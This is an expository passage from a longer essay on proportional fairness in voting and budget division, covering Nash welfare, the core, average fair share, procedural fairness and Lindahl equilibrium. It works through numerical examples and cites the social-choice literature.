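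Kroer and Peters derive the weighted condition by asking what an extra euro would do. Each voter has a budget B_i, and the budgets add up to the total B. At the best allocation, an extra euro must add the same amount, λ, to the weighted sum of log utilities whichever funded project receives it, since otherwise moving money between projects would increase the sum. An extra euro for an unfunded project must add λ or less. Multiplying each project's gain per extra euro by the amount spent on it and adding up gives λB. Adding up the same total by voter gives B, because each voter contributes B_i times u_i(x)/u_i(x), which is B_i. Hence λ = 1, whatever the utilities are.

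A voter with twice the weight has the same effect as two voters with identical utilities. Voters 1 and 2 in the shared room have identical utilities, so we can treat them as a single voter with a weight of 2/3. More generally, suppose their combined weight is w and voter 3's is 1 − w. When music gets all the hours, table tennis scores w/0.6 and quiet reading scores (1 − w)/0.6. Neither score exceeds 1 when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, so music gets all the hours in that range. Above 0.6, table tennis gets a share of (5w − 3)/2, which is 1/6 when w is 2/3, 1/2 when w is 0.8, and 1 when w is 1. If voter 3's vote counted double, w would be 1/2 and music would get all the hours.

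### Why the theorem needs lotteries

Suppose two voters must choose between two options and cannot mix them. One option gives them utilities of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 4. The product of utilities is 4 in both cases, so both options maximise Nash welfare. Neither is proportionally fair, because switching from either option to the other multiplies one voter's utility by 4 and the other's by 1/4, an average of 17/8.

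The even lottery over (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives each voter an expected utility of 2.5, for a product of 6.25. Moving to either option multiplies one voter's utility by 1.6 and the other's by 0.4, which average to 1, so the even lottery is proportionally fair. Without lotteries, the proof that the largest product implies proportional fairness fails because it depends on a small step. Going a tenth of the way from (4, 1) to (1, 4) would give utilities of 3.7 and 1.3 and raise the product from 4 to 4.81, but the voters can't take that step if they have to pick one option.

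The tie between the options isn't the problem. Add a third option, a compromise that gives each voter the same utility k:

- If k is 2.5 or more, the compromise is proportionally fair and has the largest product.
- If k is between 2 and 2.5, the compromise has the largest product of the three, but it isn't proportionally fair.
- If k is below 2, the compromise loses to the two original options, and none of the three is proportionally fair.

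We can draw the middle case, with k = 2.2, by putting voter 1's utility on one axis and voter 2's on the other. The compromise has the largest product if no option lies above the curve on which the product of utilities is 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. It is proportionally fair if no option lies above the straight line on which the utilities add up to 4.4. The line touches the curve at the compromise and lies below it everywhere else. The option (4, 1) lies between the line and the curve, because its utilities add up to 5 but their product is 4.

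Any point below the line is also below the curve, so a proportionally fair option has the largest product whether or not mixing is possible. The converse requires that no available option lies in the gap between the line and the curve, and lotteries guarantee this. If an option in the gap were available, so would be its mixtures with the compromise, and some of those lie above the curve, so the compromise would not have the largest product. The same argument works with more voters, with a flat surface in place of the line.

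If a group has to pick a single indivisible option, a proportionally fair option may not exist, but any that does still maximises the product of utilities. The bound on Nash welfare and the uniqueness of the utilities also hold, because their proofs don't use mixtures.

The product of utilities can be a poor guide when no proportionally fair option exists. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) construct a family of examples in which voters decide several issues, each with two possible outcomes. The example with ten issues has twenty voters. Ten of them each care about only one issue, a different one for each voter, and get a utility of 1 if it has the first outcome and 0 otherwise. The other ten each get 1 for every issue that has the second outcome and 1/10 for every issue that has the first.

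If the first outcome wins on every issue, every voter has a utility of 1. This combination has the largest product of utilities, because any other leaves somebody with 0. But choosing the second outcome on every issue would give half of the voters a utility of 10 and the other half 0. The average ratio of new to old utility for that move is (10 × 0 + 10 × 10)/20 = 5, or m/2 in the general version with m issues, which is far above the limit of 1 for proportional fairness. Fain and colleagues think that choosing the second outcome everywhere is arguably fairer, since half the voters agree on it and the other half cannot agree on anything.

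Lotteries remove the conflict here too. In the proportionally fair lottery, each issue has the first outcome with probability 5/9. The ten voters with a single issue get 5/9 each, and the other ten get 5 each, half their maximum.

### What the other assumptions do

The equivalence would fail trivially without the assumption that every voter values at least one alternative. If one voter had a utility of 0 for every alternative, the product of utilities would be zero for every lottery, so every lottery would maximise it, but their PF values would still differ.

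The proof does not require utilities to be share-weighted averages. It also works if each extra euro for a project does less good than the last. A mixture of x and y is then worth at least as much to each voter as the weighted average of their utilities from x and y, so the product after a small step towards y is at least as large as it would be with averages. However, we must now check mixtures as well as single alternatives, because the best lottery to move to might be a mixture.

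The theorem fails if each extra unit of money does more good than the last. Suppose that two people want different projects, and that each person's utility is the square of their project's share of the budget. An equal split gives each of them a utility of 1/4 and maximises the product of their utilities. Giving one project the whole budget would multiply one person's utility by 4 and reduce the other's to zero, an average ratio of 2, so the equal split isn't proportionally fair. No other split is either, because a proportionally fair split would maximise the product. The theorem can fail in the same way when a project needs most of the budget before it does any good.

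### Who proved it?

No one person discovered this result, and parts of it are older than the name "proportional fairness". For goods that people divide up and consume separately, Cookson and colleagues cite a 1981 volume by Kenneth Arrow and others for the fact that the market equilibrium with equal budgets passes the percentage test. They credit Edmund Eisenberg (1961) with showing that the same equilibrium maximises the product.

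The network version of this equivalence dates from the 1990s and has transfer rates in place of utilities. The algorithms of Kelly and colleagues settle at rates that pass the percentage test and also maximise the weighted sum of their logarithms. Feasible rates can be mixed just as lotteries can, because if two sets of rates are within the links' capacities, so is their average.

Kroer and Peters point out that the same maximisation problem appears in finance, when an investor wants the largest average logarithm of returns. The alternatives are stocks, the voters are equally likely states of the market, and a "utility" is the factor by which a stock multiplies the money invested in it. The theorem then implies that the portfolio with the fastest long-run growth is the one for which every other portfolio's return, divided by this portfolio's return, averages at most 1.

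The equivalence reached public budgeting in the 2010s. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) call the allocation with the largest sum of log utilities "proportionally fair" and describe it as an extension of Nash's bargaining solution. The 2018 paper on indivisible goods gives the slope argument in three lines, as a step towards a guarantee for groups, and calls it a folklore proof. Ebadian and colleagues cite that argument to show that a lottery with a PF value of 1 exists, and they describe the bound that the PF value gives on Nash welfare as well known.

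Cookson and colleagues prove both directions in one theorem, along with a third equivalent condition, Lindahl equilibrium (a market equilibrium with personal prices). They too call the theorem folklore, but they give a full proof.

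## What does proportional fairness guarantee to groups of voters?

Proportional fairness guarantees each of n voters at least 1/n of the utility they would get from their favourite alternative. This individual guarantee shrinks as the electorate grows. If 300 of 1,000 voters want a library, giving it only 0.1% of the budget would meet the guarantee for each of them. In a large electorate, a useful guarantee has to cover groups, and proportional fairness provides one, known as the core.

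### The core

The core comes from cooperative game theory, which studies when some of the people in a common arrangement would do better to leave it and act on their own. A group S of voters *blocks* a lottery x if there is a lottery y such that

(|S|/n)·u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every voter i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here |S| is the number of voters in the group. A lottery is in the core if no group blocks it.

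The factor |S|/n is easiest to understand as a share of a budget. If every voter owns an equal part of the budget, 30% of the voters can leave with 30% of it and spend it in the proportions y. Since utilities are share-weighted averages, this gives each member i a utility of 0.3 u_i(y). If the shares are probabilities, the group gets its preferred lottery y with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise.

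The core is a modest test because it counts only what the group could achieve with its own share. It ignores the possibility that outsiders might well spend their money on something that members of the group also like. Like the PF value, the core also depends on the zero of each voter's utility scale. Adding a positive constant to all of a voter's utilities makes that voter less likely to gain by leaving.

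If seven voters support a park and three support a library, the seven block any split that gives the park less than 70%, and the three block any split that gives the library less than 30%, so only the 70–30 split is in the core.

The shared room is less clear-cut. The proportionally fair lottery, with a sixth of the hours for table tennis and the rest for music, gives the three voters 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Voters 1 and 2 together own two-thirds of the hours, and the best they can do is play table tennis throughout, which gives each of them the 2/3 they already have. Voter 3 could secure only 1/3 alone, which is less than 1/2. If voters 1 and 3 left together, voter 1 would need all of their combined two-thirds for table tennis just to break even, and voter 3 would get nothing. The three together can't improve on the lottery either, because it is Pareto optimal.

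All three voters block random dictatorship, even though it seems to respect equal ownership by letting each voter direct a third of the hours to their own favourite. It gives them 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, while splitting the hours 20% to table tennis and 80% to music would give them 0.68, 0.68 and 0.48. Fain and colleagues used an example with the same structure in 2016 to argue against letting every voter control 1/n of a public budget. When voters each spend their share on their own favourite, they miss the chance to fund something they all like nearly as much.

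Some definitions, including the one in that 2016 paper, let a group block only if every member strictly gains. Suppose two voters each have utility 1 for alternative b, and voter 1 also has utility 1 for alternative a, while voter 2 has none. An even split gives voter 1 a utility of 1 and voter 2 a utility of 1/2. Putting everything on b would raise voter 2's utility to 1 and leave voter 1's unchanged. Because voter 1 can't strictly gain, no group blocks the even split under this weaker definition.

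### Shares of the budget and shares of utility

The inequality above scales down utilities, while the example of leaving with 30% of the money scales down the budget. The two are equivalent in the basic model, but not when money has diminishing returns.

Suppose a project gives its supporters a utility equal to the square root of its share of the budget, and a quarter of the voters care only about this project. A guarantee based on money entitles them to the utility they would get from a quarter of the budget, which is √(1/4) = 1/2. A guarantee based on scaled utility entitles them to a quarter of the utility they would get from the whole budget, which is 1/4. An allocation that gives them a utility of 0.3 therefore meets the second guarantee but not the first. With diminishing returns, the guarantee based on scaled utility is always the weaker one.

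Kroer and Peters show that the Nash rule can fail the core when projects have spending caps, although other researchers had proved that it satisfies the core for all utilities with diminishing returns. They explain that both results are correct because the earlier one concerns scaled utilities and theirs concerns scaled budgets.

For public spending, the version with money seems to me the right one, since a group of taxpayers can point to the sum it paid. But some decisions have no budget to divide. When a group settles yes-or-no issues, as in the example with ten issues, nobody can say what a quarter of the resources would be. Fain and colleagues, who scaled utilities in their 2018 paper, cite this as a drawback of the version with money.

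### From the PF value to the core

The approximate core weakens the requirement by a factor α of at least 1. A lottery x is in the α-approximate core if no group S has a lottery y with (|S|/n)·u_i(y) ≥ α·u_i(x) for every member i and strict inequality for at least one. With α = 1.1, for example, a group can object only if its share of the budget would make every member at least 10% better off.

A lottery x with a PF value of α is in the α-approximate core. Suppose some group S could object with a lottery y. Dividing the inequality by u_i(x) shows that each member's ratio u_i(y)/u_i(x) is at least αn/|S|, and at least one member's ratio is larger. The |S| members' ratios therefore add up to more than αn. The other voters' ratios can't be negative, so the average over all n voters is more than α. But the PF value α is the largest such average, so no group can object.

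For α = 1, this proves that every proportionally fair lottery is in the core. Ebadian and colleagues describe the general version as well known and derive approximate core guarantees from it for rules that use only the voters' rankings.

The table compares the PF value of each lottery for the shared room with the smallest α for which the lottery is in the α-approximate core.

| Lottery (shares of a, b, c) | PF value | Smallest α for the core | Strongest objection from |
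|---|---|---|---|
| All on a (1, 0, 0) | ∞ | ∞ | Voter 3 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.25 | 1.25 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Random dictatorship (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1.2 | 1.125 | All three voters |
| All on c (0, 0, 1) | 1.111 | 1.111 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Proportionally fair (1/6, 0, 5/6) | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The proof drops the ratios of everyone outside the group. For the uniform lottery and for music alone, this changes nothing, because voters 1 and 2 object by proposing table tennis, which gives voter 3 a ratio of zero. Under random dictatorship, the PF value comes from a move to music, which would leave voters 1 and 2 slightly worse off, so they wouldn't join the objection. The best proposal that all three could support has 37.5% table tennis and 62.5% music, and raises everyone's utility by 12.5%.

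### Like-minded groups

When S is a single voter, the core guarantees that voter at least 1/n of the utility of their favourite alternative, and when S is everyone, it requires Pareto optimality. In between, a group whose members have identical preferences gets at least |S|/n of the utility of its favourite, since it could put its whole share on that alternative.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study voters divided into camps, where no voter gets any utility from another camp's alternatives. If a camp with k members receives a total share λ of the budget, each member's utility is λ times what it would be if the camp divided the whole budget in the same proportions. The product of all voters' utilities therefore contains the factor λ^k, and the rest of the camp's contribution depends only on its internal division. Maximising the product gives the camp a share of k/n,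 where n is the total number of voters, and divides that share as the Nash rule would if the camp's members were the only voters.

Thus the park supporters can argue about which park they want without affecting the library's 30%. The egalitarian rule lacks this property. If three voters want three different alternatives, it gives each alternative a third. If two of them then agree on the same alternative, it gives that alternative a half and the remaining voter's alternative a half, so the remaining voter gains because the other two agreed.

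Most groups are less tidy, and their members share some interests but not others. With approval utilities, where a voter has a utility of 1 for approved alternatives and 0 for the rest, proportional fairness gives such a group a simple guarantee. Suppose every voter in S approves alternative a. The score of a at a proportionally fair lottery x is at most 1, so

Σ_{i in S} 1/u_i(x) ≤ n.

Dividing |S| by the left-hand side gives the harmonic mean of the group's utilities, which must therefore be at least |S|/n. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the average utility is also at least |S|/n. If 40% of the voters approve the same project, then voters in this group see an average of at least 40% of the budget go to projects they approve. Aziz and colleagues call this property *average fair share*. For a lottery with a PF value of α, the same argument gives a lower bound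 of |S|/(αn) on the average utility.

A guarantee on the harmonic mean is stronger than the same guarantee on the average. If 40 of 100 voters all approve one project, the reciprocals of their utilities add up to at most 100. If one of the 40 has a utility of only 0.02, that voter's reciprocal is 50, so the other 39 reciprocals add up to at most 50 and those voters' harmonic mean is at least 39/50 = 0.78. A member of the group can therefore have a low utility only if the others have high utilities, and only a few members can have low utilities at once.

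Aziz and colleagues prove the guarantee for averages with a different inequality, Cauchy's, and their argument doesn't need approval utilities. It shows that for any group S and any lottery y, the total utility of the group at the proportionally fair lottery is at least

(1/n)·(Σ_{i in S} √u_i(y))².

In the shared room, for all three voters, with y as music alone, the lower bound on total utility is (3·√0.6)²/3 = 1.8, and their actual total is 1.83. For voters 1 and 2, with y as table tennis, the bound is 4/3, which equals their actual total.

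### Core lotteries that are not proportionally fair

Every proportionally fair outcome is in the core, but an outcome in the core need not be proportionally fair. For example, suppose voter 2 leaves the shared room. Voter 1 has utilities 1, 0 and 0.6, and voter 3 has utilities 0, 1 and 0.6. If the timetable still gives a sixth of the hours to table tennis and the rest to music, voter 1 gets 2/3 and voter 3 gets 1/2.

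Each voter now owns half of the hours and could secure a utility of 1/2 alone. Voter 3 has exactly that and voter 1 has more. Together they can't help one without hurting the other, because voter 3's utility plus 1.5 times voter 1's is 1.5 under this timetable, and no timetable gives a larger total. The timetable is therefore in the core. But its PF value is 1.05, which is the score of music, 0.6 × (3/2 + 2)/2. Moving entirely to music would raise voter 3's utility by 20% and lower voter 1's by 10%, an average gain of 5%.

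The proportionally fair lottery chooses music with certainty and gives each voter a utility of 0.6. The core contains this lottery and every lottery that mixes music with either table tennis or reading, as long as the other activity has a probability of at most one sixth. Although the two voters have symmetric preferences, the core therefore includes some lotteries that favour one voter and some that favour the other.

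A core lottery x can't be arbitrarily far from proportional fairness, though, because its PF value is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This bound is 1.5 for two voters and about 7.5 for a thousand. If the voters are listed in decreasing order of u_i(y)/u_i(x) for any alternative lottery y, the k-th ratio is at most n/k, because otherwise the first k voters would all have ratios above n/k and would block x. The ratios therefore add up to at most n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), and dividing by n gives the bound.

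Larger gaps arise because a group blocks only if none of its members loses. Consider five voters with approval utilities, in an example adapted from Aziz and colleagues:

- Voter 1 approves a, b and c.
- Voter 2 approves only a.
- Voter 3 approves b and d.
- Voter 4 approves c and d.
- Voter 5 approves only d.

The lottery with shares of 20%, 15%, 15% and 50% for a, b, c and d gives the five voters utilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.5. No group blocks it, so it is in the core. Voters 1 and 2 both approve a, and together they could give it 40% of the budget. That would double voter 2's utility to 0.4 but reduce voter 1's from 0.5 to 0.4. Voter 2 alone can secure only 0.2, which the lottery already provides. The core therefore does not help voter 2, because voter 1 would lose by joining a deviation.

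Average fair share rules out the core lottery, which gives voters 1 and 2 an average utility of 0.35, less than the 2/5 they are owed. In this example, the requirements for voters 1 and 2 and for voters 3, 4 and 5 together allow only one lottery, with 40% on a and 60% on d. This is also the proportionally fair lottery. The core lottery is far from proportionally fair, with a PF value of 1.4.

Average fair share can't replace the core. Suppose voter 1 approves a, voter 2 approves a and b, voter 3 approves b, and voter 4 approves c. Giving 35% to a, 35% to b and 30% to c satisfies average fair share. But the first three voters control 75% of the budget, and by splitting it equally between a and b they would get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375 instead of 0.35, 0.7 and 0.35. A proportionally fair lottery satisfies average fair share and is also in the core. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based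 Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) report that the Nash rule is the only commonly studied rule that satisfies average fair share.

It can still be reasonable to stop at the core, which never weighs one voter's gain against another's loss, since a group blocks only when nobody in it is worse off. Rejecting the old timetable for voters 1 and 3 requires accepting that a 20% gain for one outweighs a 10% loss for the other. Someone who doubts that percentages of different people's utilities can be added has no reason to accept this, but can still accept every objection that the core allows. The stronger condition is worth the extra assumption if the group wants a rule that determines how much each voter gets, treats mirror-image voters alike, and protects people like voter 2 whose natural allies are already satisfied.

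### Utility and control

The guarantees so far protect voters' utility but not their influence over the decision. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, object that this leaves out an equal say. They study programs that repeatedly choose one of several options and learn which ones people like by observing how much each person benefits. In the long run, such a program settles on how often to choose each option, and these frequencies form a lottery over the options.

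The main example has two voters and two options. Voter 1 has utilities 1 and 0.99, and voter 2 has utilities 0 and 1. If the second option has probability p, the product of utilities is p − 0.01p², which increases all the way to p = 1. The Nash rule therefore always picks the second option, so voter 1 gets 0.99 out of a possible 1 but never gets their favourite option.

Caiata and colleagues define a voter's *decision share* as the total probability of the voter's favourite options. The *procedural core* applies the usual blocking test to decision shares instead of utilities. Here voter 1 has a decision share of 0 and could secure 1/2 alone, so the Nash rule's lottery fails this test. A lottery satisfies their more direct requirement, *procedural fairness*, if its probability can be divided into n equal parts, one for each voter, with each part going only to that voter's favourites. They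 prove that every lottery in the procedural core is procedurally fair, and that maximising the product of decision shares produces a lottery in the procedural core.

The last result is the Nash rule applied to simplified ballots, where each voter approves only their favourites. If voters have approval utilities, a decision share equals a utility, so the two cores coincide. The cores conflict only when voters also get some utility from their second choices.

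The case for equal control is partly about turn-taking. Caiata and colleagues imagine two children who rank the seats in a car: front, back right, back left. One always sits in the back right, and the other alternates between the front and the back left. Their utilities may be equal, but only one ever sits in the front. Caiata and colleagues also cite research on courts, including the case of a woman who left angry after a judge dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her evidence.

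I find another of their examples more persuasive. Voter 1 has utilities 0.4 and 1 for two options, and voter 2 has 1 and 0.6. The Nash rule gives the second option, voter 1's favourite, a probability of 11/12, so the voters get expected utilities of 0.95 and 0.63. An even lottery would give them 0.7 and 0.8. Voter 2 loses most of their influence because they like their second choice somewhat more than voter 1 likes theirs.

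But equal control can greatly reduce a voter's utility. In the first example it requires an even lottery, which raises voter 1's utility from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts voter 2's from 1 to 0.5. In the shared room every voter has a single favourite, so the only procedurally fair lottery is random dictatorship, which is worse for voter 3 than the proportionally fair lottery and better for nobody. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. In their 7,776 simulated decisions with two to ten voters, procedurally fair lotteries reduced total utility and equality only slightly. The preferences were randomly generated, so this result concerns typical cases and doesn't rule out losses as large as voter 2's.

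The requirement is also sensitive to tiny differences. If voter 1 valued the second option at 1 instead of 0.99, both options would be voter 1's favourites, and always choosing the second would pass every procedural test. A change too small for voter 1 to notice would decide whether voter 2 gets 1 or 0.5. The courtroom evidence gives the requirement little support, because it shows that people want a hearing, not that they want a fixed fraction of the verdicts. The Nash rule already takes every voter's preferences into account.

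Moreover, the Nash rule does give every voter an equal share of the decision in a looser sense. *Funding Public Projects*, to use the short title of *Funding Public Projects* (2020), proves this for people who contribute money to a pool and approve some of the projects: the rule's allocation can be split so that each person's money goes only to projects that the person approves. The idea extends to other utilities. Assign to voter i the part

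x(a)·u_i(a)/(n·u_i(x))

of each alternative's share. Each voter's parts add up to 1/n, and the parts of each alternative add up to its share in the lottery, because every alternative in use has a score of 1. In the shared room, voters 1 and 2 each put 1/12 into table tennis and 1/4 into music, and voter 3 puts 1/3 into music.

The two sides agree that each voter is entitled to 1/n of the decision, but disagree about whether a voter's share may go to a second choice. I think it should be allowed to for a budget, because a voter whose money helps to pay for something they value almost as much as their favourite has little to complain about, especially if others also pay towards it. The car seats are harder, since children may care about getting their turn in the front as well as about where they sit. The Nash rule could take this into account if it were included in their utilities, but someone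 would have to ask the children about it first.

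## How is proportional fairness related to market equilibrium?

If each voter's 1/n of the decision goes only to alternatives that the voter values, these shares can be treated as purchases. For any proportionally fair lottery, there are prices at which every voter, given 1/n of the money, would choose to buy that same lottery. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl.

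In an ordinary market, people pay the same price for bread and buy different amounts. A town's residents can't buy different amounts of a park, because they all get the same one. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everyone buys the same amount but at different prices.

### The conditions

Give every voter a budget of 1/n, and let p_i(a) be the price that voter i faces for a full unit of alternative a, meaning a share of 1. In the definition that Cookson and colleagues use, a lottery x and a set of non-negative prices form a Lindahl equilibrium under three conditions:

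- Every voter can afford x, so Σ_a p_i(a)·x(a) is at most 1/n.
- No voter can afford anything better. If a list of non-negative shares y costs voter i at most 1/n, then u_i(y) is at most u_i(x).
- The voters' prices for each alternative add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if x gives the alternative a positive share.

The last condition involves a hypothetical producer who can supply any alternative at a cost of 1 per unit and collects a payment from every voter, since they all use it. If the voters' prices for an alternative added up to more than 1, the producer would want to supply an unlimited amount. If they added up to less, the producer would lose money on every unit and supply none.

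In the example with seven park supporters and three library supporters, each voter has a budget of 1/10. A park supporter pays 1/7 per unit of park and nothing for the library, so they can buy 7/10 of a unit of park. A library supporter pays 1/3 per unit of library and nothing for the park, so they can buy 3/10 of a unit of library. No voter can therefore afford an outcome they prefer to the 70–30 split.

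### From ratios to prices and back

Suppose x is proportionally fair, and set

p_i(a) = u_i(a)/(n·u_i(x)).

The sum of the voters' prices for a is then (1/n) Σ_i u_i(a)/u_i(x), which is the score of a at x. Proportional fairness requires every score to be at most 1, and exactly 1 for alternatives with positive probability in x, so the producer's condition holds. The other two conditions hold because any list of shares y costs voter i u_i(y)/(n·u_i(x)). The lottery x therefore costs exactly 1/n, and anything that gives the voter more utility costs more.

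Conversely, take any equilibrium, with whatever prices support it. Voter i could spend the whole budget on alternative a, which would buy 1/(n·p_i(a)) units and give a utility of u_i(a)/(n·p_i(a)). This can't exceed u_i(x), so

p_i(a) ≥ u_i(a)/(n·u_i(x)).

If the price is zero, u_i(a) must also be zero, because otherwise the voter would demand an unlimited amount of a. Summing over the voters shows that the score of a is at most the sum of the prices for a, which is at most 1. This holds for every alternative, so x is proportionally fair. Since the proportionally fair lotteries are the ones that maximise Nash welfare, they are also the same as the market equilibrium lotteries.

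In the shared room, the proportionally fair lottery gives table tennis 1/6 of the hours and music 5/6, and the voters' utilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. The formula gives these prices:

| | Table tennis | Quiet reading | Music | Cost of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

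Quiet reading gets no hours because the three voters would together pay only 2/3 for a unit that costs 1 to supply.

The prices of table tennis and music are fixed, because the formula gives a lower bound on each price and the lottery already uses up everyone's budget at those bounds. The price of an unused alternative can vary. For example, voter 3's price for reading could be anything from 2/3 to 1 without changing what anyone buys.

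### Who pays for what

Kroer and Peters define voter i's contribution to a project as the voter's price for the project multiplied by the project's share. This contribution equals the voter's part of the project in the earlier split of the decision. The price is therefore the fraction of the project's cost that the voter covers. For example, voters 1 and 2 each cover 30% of the music and voter 3 covers 40%.

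Voters divide their budgets in proportion to the utility they get from each project. Voter 1 gets 1/6 from table tennis and 1/2 from music, so puts three times as much money into music. Voters pay nothing for a project with a positive share if they get no utility from it, because otherwise they could buy a better lottery by moving that money to something they value. Kroer and Peters describe this as a kind of fixed point, because when all voters divide their budgets this way, the contributions to each project add up to its current share. They trace this view to Guerdjikova and Nehring (2014), whom they also credit with an axiomatic characterisation of the Nash rule.

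Voters share costs in the Lindahl equilibrium, whereas under random dictatorship each voter in effect pays the full price of 1 for their own favourite. There, voter 3's budget buys reading for a third of the hours, which is worth 1/3 to them. In the Lindahl equilibrium, the others cover 60% of the cost of music, so the same budget covers voter 3's share of the cost for 5/6 of the hours, which is worth 1/2 to them.

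### Dividing private goods

Lindahl equilibrium is designed for things that everyone shares, but it also covers dividing things that people consume separately. *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, by Gul and Pesendorfer (2025), has an example in which Ann and Bob must divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both cakes equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts.

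We can turn this into a vote by making each alternative a complete list of who gets which cake. There are four such lists, and a lottery over them gives the same expected utilities as cutting the cakes. If Ann gets both cakes with probability 1/3, and otherwise gets the peanut cake while Bob gets the chocolate cake, her expected utility is the same as if she had the peanut cake and a third of the chocolate cake.

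| Alternative | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Ann's price | Bob's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann gets peanut, Bob gets chocolate | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann gets chocolate, Bob gets peanut | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The product of utilities is largest when Ann gets the peanut cake and Bob gets the chocolate cake. At the prices in the table, each can just afford their cake with a budget of 1/2, and neither can afford anything they like better.

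The personal prices in the table come from a single price list, on which each cake costs 1/2. Ann's and Bob's prices for an alternative are the market prices of the cakes each would get under it, so every row adds up to 1, the total price of the two cakes. An outcome in which people with equal budgets buy their favourite bundles at common prices, with nothing left over, is called a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Eisenberg showed in 1961 that such an equilibrium maximises the product of utilities. His result extended his 1959 work with David Gale to unequal budgets, where the weights in the product are the budgets. As Cookson and colleagues explain, the equivalence for private goods is thus a special case of the one for lotteries.

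The recasting is mostly useful for proofs, because ten goods and three people give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 alternatives, while an ordinary market needs only ten prices. However, Gul and Pesendorfer give a case with indivisible goods in which only the larger market has an equilibrium. One person has a utility of 1 for having both of two goods and 0 otherwise, and the other has a utility of 1 for having either. Each has a budget of 1/2 and can buy chances of getting each good. A fair outcome would give the first person both goods half the time, so the two prices would have to add up to 1. Then the cheaper good would cost at most 1/2, and the second person could buy it with certainty, which would leave the first person with nothing. No prices for the separate goods clear the market. If they buy chances of whole allocations instead, an equilibrium exists, and each of them gets what they want half the time.

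### Lindahl, Foley and the voters

In 1919 Lindahl proposed that people should pay personalised taxes towards public goods. In 1970 Duncan Foley turned this idea into the equilibrium used here, named it after Lindahl, and proved that it exists and lies in the core. Foley's existence proof assumes that everyone wants more of every good, so it doesn't cover a voter who cares only about the library. It also uses a fixed-point theorem, so it doesn't show how to find the equilibrium.

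Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1954, most economists studying public goods have asked how much a society should spend on them in total when people have a reason to hide how much they benefit. In 2016, Fain and colleagues took the total as given and asked only how voters should divide it. They found that for utilities like the ones here, the Lindahl equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities, so one can compute it without using prices. Other researchers had already recommended the Nash rule for such decisions because of how it treats groups, but had not connected it to Lindahl equilibrium.

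### Which axioms lead to the product?

An axiomatic argument starts from requirements that a rule ought to meet and shows that only one rule meets them. Gul and Pesendorfer restate a version of Nash's theorem for any number of people, due to John Harsanyi (1959), which has these substantive requirements:

- Changing the unit or the zero of one person's utility scale doesn't change which outcome the rule selects, provided that the utility of disagreement changes with it.
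- If the group must give a single prize to one of its n members, each member gets it with probability 1/n.
- If the rule selects an outcome from a large set of possibilities, it also selects that outcome from any smaller set that contains it, as long as disagreement would leave everyone with the same utility in both.

With the further condition that the rule selects nothing that these requirements don't force it to select, only the Nash rule is left.

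To apply this argument to the shared room, we can compare the room with a raffle for a prize worth 2 to voter 1, 2 to voter 2 and 1.5 to voter 3. By the first two requirements, each voter should have a one-third chance of winning, which gives expected utilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Table tennis is worth as much to the three voters as raffle chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, music as much as chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and reading as much as chances of 0, 0 and 2/3. The raffle can therefore give the voters any utilities that the room can. The raffle's fair outcome, (2/3, 2/3, 1/2), is also possible in the room, so by the third requirement the group should choose it there.

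The raffle chances are the Lindahl prices. The raffle can match every use of the room only because the chances for each use add up to 1 or less, which is the condition for proportional fairness.

The third requirement, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the questionable one. In the cake example, it supports Bob, who can say that they would get one cake each if he weren't allergic, and that his allergy only removes possibilities they wouldn't have chosen anyway. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) also gives Ann's reply that Bob has no use for the peanut cake, so only the chocolate cake is in dispute and they should cut it in half.

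Gul and Pesendorfer accept both arguments. They strengthen the third requirement so that it also applies when the larger problem has a better disagreement point. Ann can then compare the situation with one in which she already has the peanut cake, and the rule has to allow for her answer as well as Bob's. The result is a set of outcomes instead of a single one, ranging from the Nash rule's choice to an equal split of the chocolate cake. The set includes the proposal of another well-known bargaining theory, that Ann should get a third of the chocolate cake.

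Gul and Pesendorfer change the market to match. In the standard definition, a voter may consider any purchase that fits the budget. At a price of 0.3, voter 1 could spend 1/3 on music alone and buy 10/9 of the hours, more than exist. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the shares as probabilities and allow voters to demand only shares that add up to at most 1, which makes more lotteries into equilibria. In the shared room, suppose we charge voters 1 and 2 0.5 for table tennis, 0 for reading and 0.2 for music, and charge voter 3 0, 1 and 0.6. The prices for each use add up to 1 across the three voters. If table tennis gets 4/9 of the hours and music gets 5/9, each voter spends exactly 1/3. Voter 1 would like to spend the whole budget on music and get 5/3 of the hours, but nobody can have a probability above 1, so the lottery is the best voter 1 can do.

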